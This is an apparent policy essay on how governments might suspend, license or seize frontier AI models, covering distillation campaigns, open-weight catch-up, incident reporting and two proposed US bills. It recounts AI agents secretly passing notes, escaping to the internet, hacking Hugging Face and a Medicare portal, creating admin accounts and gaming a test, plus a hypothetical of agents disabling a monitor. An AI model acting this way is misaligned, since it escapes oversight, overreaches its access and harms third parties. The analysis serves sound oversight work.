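Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, without access to the weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic based these claims about its rivals on its own records. If they are right, competitors would already be learning from the model that Tarn released on Monday by the time an order arrived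 on Tuesday.

Anthropic adds that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A government that suspended Tarn's model because its refusals were weak might then face several imitations that don't refuse harmful requests at all.

The best-known accusation concerns Fable 5 itself. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported the company's claim that it performed competitively with Fable 5. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been on general release for only about 18 days when K3 came out. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot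 probably used Fable's outputs to improve a model that was already far advanced, since 18 days is very little time to build one.

How much distillation helps is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from admittedly patchy evidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power. The paper puts the saving at probably less than tenfold, which is roughly the gap between the leading American developers and many of their Chinese and open-weight competitors. Small copies also lose much of the original model's ability. On a set of hard school mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. However, the savings can be much larger for a single narrow skill, and some of the abilities that worry governments, such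 as attacking power stations, are narrow.

Suspension works better against distillation than against the other kinds of copying, because competitors keep the outputs they have collected but cannot collect more once the model is switched off. Epoch AI points out that limiting a model to selected customers has a similar effect.

Not everyone considers distillation theft. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese response to the American campaign, describes it as a widely accepted industry technique. The paper reports that the White House issued a memorandum against the practice in April, that both houses of Congress were advancing bills, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a joint system to counter it.

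### How soon others catch up

Even if nobody copied Tarn's model, somebody would eventually publish one as good. Epoch AI measured how long this takes, using an index that combines the results of many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap averaged four months, compared with an average of three from January 2023 to October 2025.

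The test of "significantly better" favored the open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it had the higher score in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's actual score had to be higher, the gap would be six months.

There are two other reasons to think four months is too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals. Epoch's other reason is that leading developers do not always release their best models,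 so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

AISI tested hacking directly, because an average over many abilities may be a poor guide to the dangerous ones. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (released that February). AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI concluded that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

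AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker would face. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI, the American testing body, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to estimate the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

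How close Kimi K3 comes to the leading American models depends on the test. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous hacking abilities, and that K3 rivalled the leading American models on key tests only ten weeks later. However, AISI and CAISI later jointly tested K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the American models and failed at the hardest levels. A claim of general equality five weeks after Fable 5's launch was therefore a poor guide to the ability that had worried Lutnick.

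The average lag may also be a poor guide to the models that a government would most want to stop, because those models have probably just made a large jump in hacking ability. AISI recorded some of its largest such jumps in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

### What a suspension buys in that time

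Suppose the $5bn of harm from Tarn's model is spread evenly over a year, and that any equally capable open model would do the same damage from the day it appeared. If one appears after four months, even an immediate and complete suspension prevents only a third of the harm, about $1.7bn, which is less than the $2bn cost of acting. If one appears after seven months, the suspension prevents about $2.9bn and is worthwhile. A suspension is therefore worth its cost at one end of AISI's range but not at the other, so a government could not be sure from the published estimates whether to impose one.

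This calculation leaves out what defenders can do during the delay. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. If power companies used the first four months to prevent a third of the later harm, the suspension would save about another $1.1bn, bringing the total to about $2.8bn.

A suspension loses much of this benefit if it also shuts out defenders. The June order did this at first by cutting off allied governments' access to Mythos. Restricting Tarn's model to power companies and security researchers would make better use of four months than switching it off for everyone.

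### Powers that multiply the copies

A compulsory licence of the full model makes the problem worse by adding holders of the weights. If each holder independently had a 3% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of a leak would be 3% with Tarn alone and about 17% with Tarn and five licensees. These figures are invented, but each added holder does raise the risk, and the licensees may be worse at security than the company that built the model.

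The licence also weakens any later suspension. The government would have to stop six companies, each with its own customers and lawyers, and if the weights leaked, orders against all six would not stop others from running the model. A government that may want to suspend a model later has good reason to license only hosted access.

A government that holds the weights itself, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* favours, has another copy to protect. Officials who only want to test a model can reduce the risk of a leak by working on the developer's own computers.

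The threat of seizure might also push a developer to publish its weights early, though this is conjecture based on incentives. A developer that expects to lose control of its model either way may prefer to release it to everyone rather than hand it to the government. Publication would also make a takeover almost pointless, and it would be a commitment in Schelling's sense, because no pressure could make the developer undo it.

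Most leading developers would lose far too much money by publishing their weights. If Tarn's closed model is worth $10bn to it and an open release would earn only $1bn from related services, publishing makes financial sense only if the chance of an uncompensated seizure is above 90%. A company that gains nearly as much from openness is more likely to publish. If its model is worth $1.2bn closed and $1bn open, a 17% chance of seizure is enough to justify publishing. Companies would have less reason to publish if the government compensated them for seized models, or if it had a reputation for seizing models only from careless companies.

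A developer could also protect itself less dramatically by placing copies of the weights with many partners, at home and abroad, before it releases a risky model. Each copy lowers s, just as each dependent customer raises C. Placing copies and signing up customers both look like ordinary business.

### What a copy lacks

Anyone who copies the weights still needs hardware to run the model. The trillion-weight model that fits on a portable drive needs at least 500 gigabytes of fast memory to run well, far more than a home computer has. Serving it to millions of people takes a data centre, and a government can find the owner and give them orders. Training a successor takes much more computing power. Epoch AI regards computing power as the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and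 Z.ai (then usually called Zhipu) combined.

The need for computing power to run a copied model protects the public better against mass use than against a single attack. At the prices the developers advertised, one of AISI's long attacks on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone who can rent computers can afford that. The need for special hardware also fades with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

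A stolen copy also stays as it was on the day of the theft, while Tarn's engineers fix faults, connect the model to new tools and train its replacement. The copy may be commercially out of date within months, but it loses value as a weapon only when its targets are repaired, and power stations replace their software slowly.

The stronger reply is that a government can still punish a release it can no longer undo. Even when s is 30%, a suspension would justify its $2bn cost if it also made other developers careful enough to prevent another $1.5bn of harm. A fine works better as a punishment, because it costs the government little and hurts Tarn just as much however many copies exist. Open release also makes detection easier, since any researcher can download the model and test it. With a 90% chance of detection and a 60% chance that the government then acts, a $1bn fine has an expected cost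 of $540m, more than the $400m that Tarn would gain by releasing early.

The threat works only on a company within the government's reach. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and Washington cannot suspend Moonshot or collect a fine from it in Beijing. It can restrict the company's access to American chips, cloud computing and customers, and Axios suggested in July that the administration's distinction between open models and copied ones could become the basis for such measures. An American developer that has to hold back a model will still point out that a Chinese competitor may publish something similar within the year.

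## What makes an intervention hard to carry out?

If nobody has copied the model of Tarn, the hypothetical developer with weak safeguards, an order could still prevent all of the harm. To do so, officials would have to discover the danger, confirm it was real, decide to act despite the cost, and make the order work. With an 80% chance of success at each of these four stages, the chance of a suspension would be about 41%. A suspension would cost Tarn $1.5bn, so its expected loss would be $614m, more than the $400m it would gain by releasing early. At 70% per stage, the chance would fall to 24% and the expected loss to $360m, so Tarn would release the model.

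### Finding out in time

OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when agents in training that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other notes in a program meant for fetching software packages. By 26 May, some had used the same program to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the internet access at about that time.

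On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the package program. OpenAI took the program offline, closed the holes it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 of its servers.

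Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

A power that begins at public release would not have covered any of this. Even a power over internal deployment might not have covered it, because these agents were taking a test and not yet working for the company. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it says the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. A deployment licence would not have prevented the attack either, since a developer has to run tests like these to get one.

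An obvious remedy is to start the power at training and put inspectors inside the company, though inspectors could also miss warning signs. Wasil and colleagues recommended auditors modelled on the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and regular interviews with developers' employees. An inspector who had heard about the notes in May could have warned the managers handling the July crash, who did not grasp the notes' significance. But the staff who investigated the June alarm knew the company's systems well and still let the test continue, so an inspector might have made the same mistake.

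An inspector with legal rights could at least choose what to examine. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period, although OpenAI described them in its own report. American states began to use their legal powers only in August, when Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and others asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

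### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

Earlier, on 19 June, another OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a government statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved files that were not public. The portal held aggregate figures and no patients' medical histories. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

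OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's Medicare breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off inbox of the Australian agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent, 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI had taken about 54 of those days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. The government's systems had also failed to detect the intrusion, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026).

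Australia plans to make AI companies report such incidents, and to create a regulator that covers development as well as deployment. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. The government intends to introduce its bill in 2027. The review behind the plan only asks officials to consider time limits for reports. It sets no rule or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

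A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have cut OpenAI's reporting delay from 29 days to three. It wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before the incident was found, because a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about. Detection could even take longer if companies decided that searching old records would only expose them to penalties. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This would reduce the risk that companies avoid looking for past incidents.

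The nine days should be the easiest to shorten. Wasil and colleagues had suggested a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, and regular drills to check that warnings reach the right officials. Both are inexpensive, but they help only after somebody has noticed a problem.

### Telling a dangerous model from a disputed test

When officials hear of a danger, they need to check whether it is real. In the United States this job falls mainly to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, which has a budget of $15m. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that this is too little to assess models systematically, and that people across the political spectrum consider CAISI understaffed. If five leading developers each released three major models a year and CAISI spent its whole budget on testing them, it would have $1m for each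 model, while training one could cost $100m.

Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66m a year in 2025. But both bodies test models only by agreement, so developers decide what the testers see and can stop cooperating if they dislike the conclusions. This gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100m a year. More money would buy more staff and computing power but would not immediately produce reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology, another think tank, points out that experts have not agreed on how to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the risk that people will lose control of it. The institute was analysing a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June, under which CAISI would test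 every frontier model before release but could not block one. A developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline, so Tarn could release its model on schedule whenever CAISI fell behind.

Even a fairly good test can leave officials unsure whether a model is dangerous. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, the test flags nine dangerous ones and 18 safe ones, so a flagged model has a one in three chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would do $5bn of harm, suspending a flagged one prevents about $1.7bn of harm on average, which is less than the $2bn cost of suspending Tarn's model. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the probability would rise to 69% and the harm prevented to about $3.5bn, which is more than the cost of suspension. This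 assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but two teams that use the same set of questions are likely to be wrong about the same models.

Scores can also misrepresent what a model can do. In the test behind the Hugging Face attack, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Most of the agents that discussed the test on their message board had already worked out the right code from material on the internet. OpenAI's scoring program did not check how an agent had found the code, so it could have counted these answers as successes. The scores also did not reflect that the same agents were meanwhile breaking into a real company. A regulator would have needed the full record of what the agents did.

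In a dispute, officials can separately repeat the test to see whether the model has the ability, run it again with the safeguards that ordinary users face, and check whether models already on sale can do the same. Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about Fable 5 only on the last two points. According to Sexton, the warning about Fable 5 went to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations, and the order did not follow any systematic comparison with other models. Consulting the department's own testers at CAISI first might have delayed the order by a day or two but made the case for it much stronger. If a model could do serious damage within hours, officials may have to suspend it before testing it.

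### Stopping a model and running one

A developer can suspend a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, because every request passes through computers it controls.

Stopping a model inside the company can take longer. OpenAI began to contain its agents on 20 July. By 23 July it had locked away the weights and believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic. Staff also had to delete 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Stopping the original model would not have been enough, because on 19 July a different model had found secret keys left behind by the earlier agents and used them to regain control of the package program.

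OpenAI had strong reasons to finish this work quickly, but it still took nine days. Outside inspectors dealing with a reluctant developer would need to know about every version of the model and every machine it ran on. Requiring developers to keep a list of these and maintain a working shutdown procedure would help a great deal, although even an honest developer can overlook a version, as OpenAI did.

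Taking over a model is much harder, because the weights are only part of the service. Officials would also need the software that spreads the work across many chips, the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the system that checks customers' accounts, and people who watch for abuse. They would need Tarn's training code, its training data and a lot of spare computing power to repair the safeguards. Moving the model to government computers would create a second copy to protect, but Tarn's employees would still hold the passwords if it stayed where it was.

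Governments have usually dealt with this problem by keeping the staff. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, his commerce secretary asked the steel companies' presidents to run the mills for the government. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took it over and offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. Officials could make Tarn's engineers a similar offer, and many would probably accept if they thought the takeover was justified.

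A government that gives orders to a company still cannot make its engineers stay, and rivals would be eager to hire them. Officials would also depend on the people who built the weak safeguards to tell them whether the new ones worked. Repairs take time even with willing staff. Anthropic's engineers, who knew Fable 5 well, needed more than two weeks to return it to service with a better classifier.

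Tarn's board therefore has much less reason to fear a takeover than a suspension. This doesn't matter much as long as users can manage without the model. But if hospitals or power companies rely on it, the government may be unable to either suspend it or run it.

### Reasons for a government to hesitate

Governments may themselves be unable to manage without a model, as the six-month phase-out of Claude suggests. An agency can reduce this dependence by keeping a second supplier and practising the switch. Some agencies may not need a frontier model at all. The Australian government has told its departments that they do not need the most advanced models to protect their systems, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. But that advice is about cyber defence, and an army that uses a model to plan operations may find the model much harder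 to replace.

For private users, the nearest comparison to suspending a model may be the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled flights. Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against such failures, put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4bn, including about $1.9bn in health care and $1.1bn in banking. Ministers would worry about this kind of disruption, although suspending a model should do less damage because customers' computers would still work and many customers could fall back on an older model.

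Officials can lower this cost by exempting the users who would suffer most. Suppose $1.2bn of the $2bn cost of suspending Tarn's model would fall on hospitals and power companies. If the government let them keep the model while they found a replacement, the suspension would cost $800m. If the exemption left a fifth of the danger in place, the suspension would still prevent $4bn of harm, for a net benefit of $3.2bn instead of $3bn. The exemption makes sense for Tarn's model because a power company that has proved its identity is unlikely to attack power stations. An exemption would not help if the model itself might misbehave, as OpenAI's agents did.

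Ministers may also fear that a suspension will help foreign competitors. How much it helps them depends on what the government stops. Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days, while the leading Chinese open-weight models trailed by months. Anthropic could continue its research during the suspension, so the country's technical lead need not have shrunk, although some customers may have switched to other products. An order to stop training would reduce the lead directly, so concern about competitors is a stronger objection to long pauses in development than to short suspensions of a finished model.

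Companies also lobby, though not all in the same direction. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a political fund with more than $100m to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20m in February 2026 to a group on the other side. OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for regulation eight days apart in June, and these differed in the same way. OpenAI's plan would not let the government's testers block a release, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Publishing test results as far as security allows, as Sexton recommends, would make it harder for a minister to ignore them under pressure from a company, though it would help less when the evidence is classified.

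A court may also end the intervention early. Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic 27 days after their announcement. If a judge lifted Tarn's suspension just as quickly, and the harm from its model were spread evenly over a year, the order would prevent only about 7% of the harm, or $370m. But if Tarn could repair its safeguards in three weeks, the order would have achieved its purpose before the judge ruled. Court challenges hinder long interventions more than short ones. A law that clearly authorised the order would make an early defeat less likely.

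### When the developer, its computers and its users are in different countries

Suppose an American company, Tarn, runs its model in a Norwegian data centre and sells it to Australian power companies. The US government could intervene most effectively, because it can order Tarn to stop the model wherever it runs. Norway could make the data centre cut Tarn off, but Tarn could restart the model elsewhere from a backup. Australia could order Tarn to stop serving Australians, but that would not protect Australian power stations from an attacker who used the model in a third country.

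A country with many users can still pressure a foreign developer to change its behaviour, even if some users evade a ban. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding age checks and clearer information about privacy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of programmers in Italy fell by about half for two working days during the ban and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose there.

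The pressure depends on the company wanting to operate in the market. When the same regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data anyway. Fines are hard to collect too. In 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5m. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the fine unenforceable. American courts have traditionally refused to collect another country's penalties, so a regulator usually needs to find money or property it can seize at home.

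In the Medicare case, Australia could not be sure that it had a crime to prosecute. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, while Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, describes this as unclear. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion. But those laws were mostly written for people who mean to break in, and OpenAI says it never intended what its agent did. Australia is now considering a separate offence of failing to prevent such harm.

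The planned Australian rules would apply to companies that want to operate advanced AI in the country. The government also hopes to attract data centres that train and run frontier models, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. Data centres in Australia would give officials hardware they could physically switch off, but the government is wary of scaring away the companies that would build them. A developer could also run its riskiest tests in another country.

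The best solution is for the developer's home government to act when another country asks. Wasil and colleagues recommended that governments agree on danger signs in advance and set up fast channels for warning each other. That could work well between allies who agree about the danger, but Australia was already in a dispute with the United States over Australia's social media rules when it learned of the Medicare breach. If the United States declined to act, Australia could still threaten OpenAI's business in Australia, but it would have no such leverage over a developer without Australian customers.

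## How could a right to intervene be designed to deter without being abused?

In June 2026 the US government took a frontier model off the market within hours, without having published any standard for doing so. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) sums up Rozenshtein's complaint as enormous power without a coherent legal framework. In October, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) still found it unclear who would order a shutdown, what the order would cover and when it would be justified. Members of Congress and developers have proposed answers, which differ most on whether officials must wait for a model to do harm before stopping it.

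### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill covers AI systems whose development took more than $100m of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others over a network and earned at least $500m from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions every year.

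Each company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut down the whole system. CISA would also have to consider requiring gentler tools for when there is a credible risk of an incident. These might let a company slow the model, disable one of its abilities, or move a customer that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

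The secretary could give an emergency order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, and all exclude structured testing:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100m.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
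- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights. The bill calls this a loss of control.

### One incident under the act

Suppose Tarn, the hypothetical developer, spent $150m on computing power for its model and earned $600m from it last year. Power companies use the model to run agents that install software updates. On 1 March, agents at one company switch off a logging program that keeps rejecting their updates. A substation fails for two hours. The failure costs $3m and injures nobody.

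The damage is far below $100m, but the agents disabled a monitoring mechanism, and the bill sets no minimum damage for that. Tarn's lawyers could argue that the agents were still pursuing the goal their operator gave them and had only chosen a bad method. They would have more trouble with the third kind of incident, because the agents' later actions left no record.

On 3 March Tarn discovers what happened. It has 15 days to report it, so officials may hear nothing until 18 March. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and any order must be proportionate. On 20 March the secretary tells Tarn to suspend its agents' access to live power systems, but lets customers keep using the model to read and write code.

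Tarn must preserve the model's weights and activity records so that investigators can find the cause and Tarn can restore the service later. It must also warn affected customers and confirm that it has obeyed. CISA then checks, with a visit if necessary. Tarn has until 22 March to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days of the request, it counts as refused. The order stays in force meanwhile, and Tarn can challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington until 19 May.

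Reporting the incident late could cost Tarn up to $2m a day, and defying the order up to $20m a day. Tarn would obey, since the whole service brings in about $1.6m a day. The fine would be a weaker deterrent for a much larger company. A developer earning $30bn a year from a model would take in about $82m a day and could pay the fine with a quarter of that. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and few companies would treat a judge's order as a business cost.

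### A danger that has not yet done harm

The act would do much less about Tarn's original plan to release a model on Monday with safeguards its testers know are weak. Officials might know about the split requests by Tuesday, but until somebody used them to do serious damage, there would probably be no incident and so no power to give an order. Officials could argue that a model helping an attacker is pursuing a goal Tarn did not intend, but the examples in that definition describe models that act on their own.

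Tarn's board would then have to estimate how likely an attacker is to exploit the flaw, instead of how likely officials are to find it. If the board puts the chance of an attack at 20% and assumes that the secretary would certainly respond with a suspension costing $1.5bn, the expected loss is $300m. Tarn gains $400m by releasing early, so it releases early. The threat deters Tarn only if the chance of an attack is above 27%, at which point the public faces a very large risk of disaster.

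The revenue test may leave another gap. On a strict reading, Tarn would fall outside the act when it released a new model, because that model would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The secretary could close this gap by counting revenue from a company's earlier models when updating the definitions.

The act might not cover an accident like the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the act covers systems offered to others and excludes structured testing. The printed bill is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so its drafters are unlikely to have had the case in mind. One could argue that agents are no longer inside a test once they break into another company's servers, but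 it would be safer to write that into the act, and to cover internal models as well.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let officials act before any harm occurs. Developers could release a model without approval, but would have to publish a report on its risks by the time of release. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage, in a single incident.

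The secretary could therefore stop Tarn on Tuesday, because the flaw threatens $5bn of damage. Tarn might answer, as Anthropic did about Fable 5, that other models can do the same. This answer could matter because the bill counts help with making a weapon only if it is "not publicly available".

Private auditors, licensed by the Commerce Department, would examine the largest developers but could not stop a release themselves. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. This duty would not help with Tarn, because only developers with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years would need such an auditor.

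The secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent to wait, the secretary could issue the order first. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving it, and the department would have to show its evidence and prove its case at that hearing. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

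The drafters also tried to deal with copying. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, an order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would also bind a business partner that knew about the order and helped the developer evade it. These rules would prevent Tarn from relaunching the same model under another name, but they would not stop a thief or a developer in Beijing.

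| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| Measures | From suspending an account to complete shutdown | Full or partial limits on development, deployment or internal use |
| Time limit | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
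| Penalty for defiance | Up to $20m a day | Up to $10m a day, and prison for wilful violations |
| Appeal | To the secretary, and to an appeals court | Hearing in the department, and courts after a final order |
| Coverage | Systems offered over a network, above the cost and revenue thresholds | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |

The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another law for that purpose, the developer could ignore the order and sue. But officials could try to avoid this limit by saying they were acting for a different reason. In June, Lutnick relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. To prevent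 this, Congress would have to cover every order that stops a model for safety or security reasons, which would also restrict the government in real export cases.

### Approval before release

A third bill would in effect require a deployment licence. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to review powerful models before their release, with the option of 30 more. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

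The two leading developers each published a framework in June. Anthropic's would likewise let the government block a model that failed its tests, while OpenAI's would not. A developer in Tarn's position would worry much more about Anthropic's, because a failed test would be enough to justify stopping the release.

OpenAI's version would still be useful if some other official could act on the results. If none could, Tarn could read the report and release the model anyway. Testers who found the split requests on Friday could report them to a commerce secretary with the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. This would separate measuring the danger from deciding what to do about it, and companies might cooperate more readily with testers who cannot punish them.

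It is harder to decide what should happen when the agency misses its deadline for reviewing a model. Treating silence as approval lets dangerous models through when the agency is understaffed, while treating it as refusal lets officials hold back a safe model, or a critic's model, by doing nothing. One compromise would be to allow the release after the deadline, but only to customers whose identity the developer has checked.

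### Where the bills stand

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. His prospects have improved, because Democrats won both chambers in November and elected him to their fourth-highest post in the House.

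*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original would override state laws on risk reports, audits and incident reporting. Her new version would override only weaker state laws, and would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory kill switches, but warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain. Democrats who want a power to intervene would also be giving it to President Trump's officials, so they have good reason to insist on strict safeguards.

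### The government as shareholder

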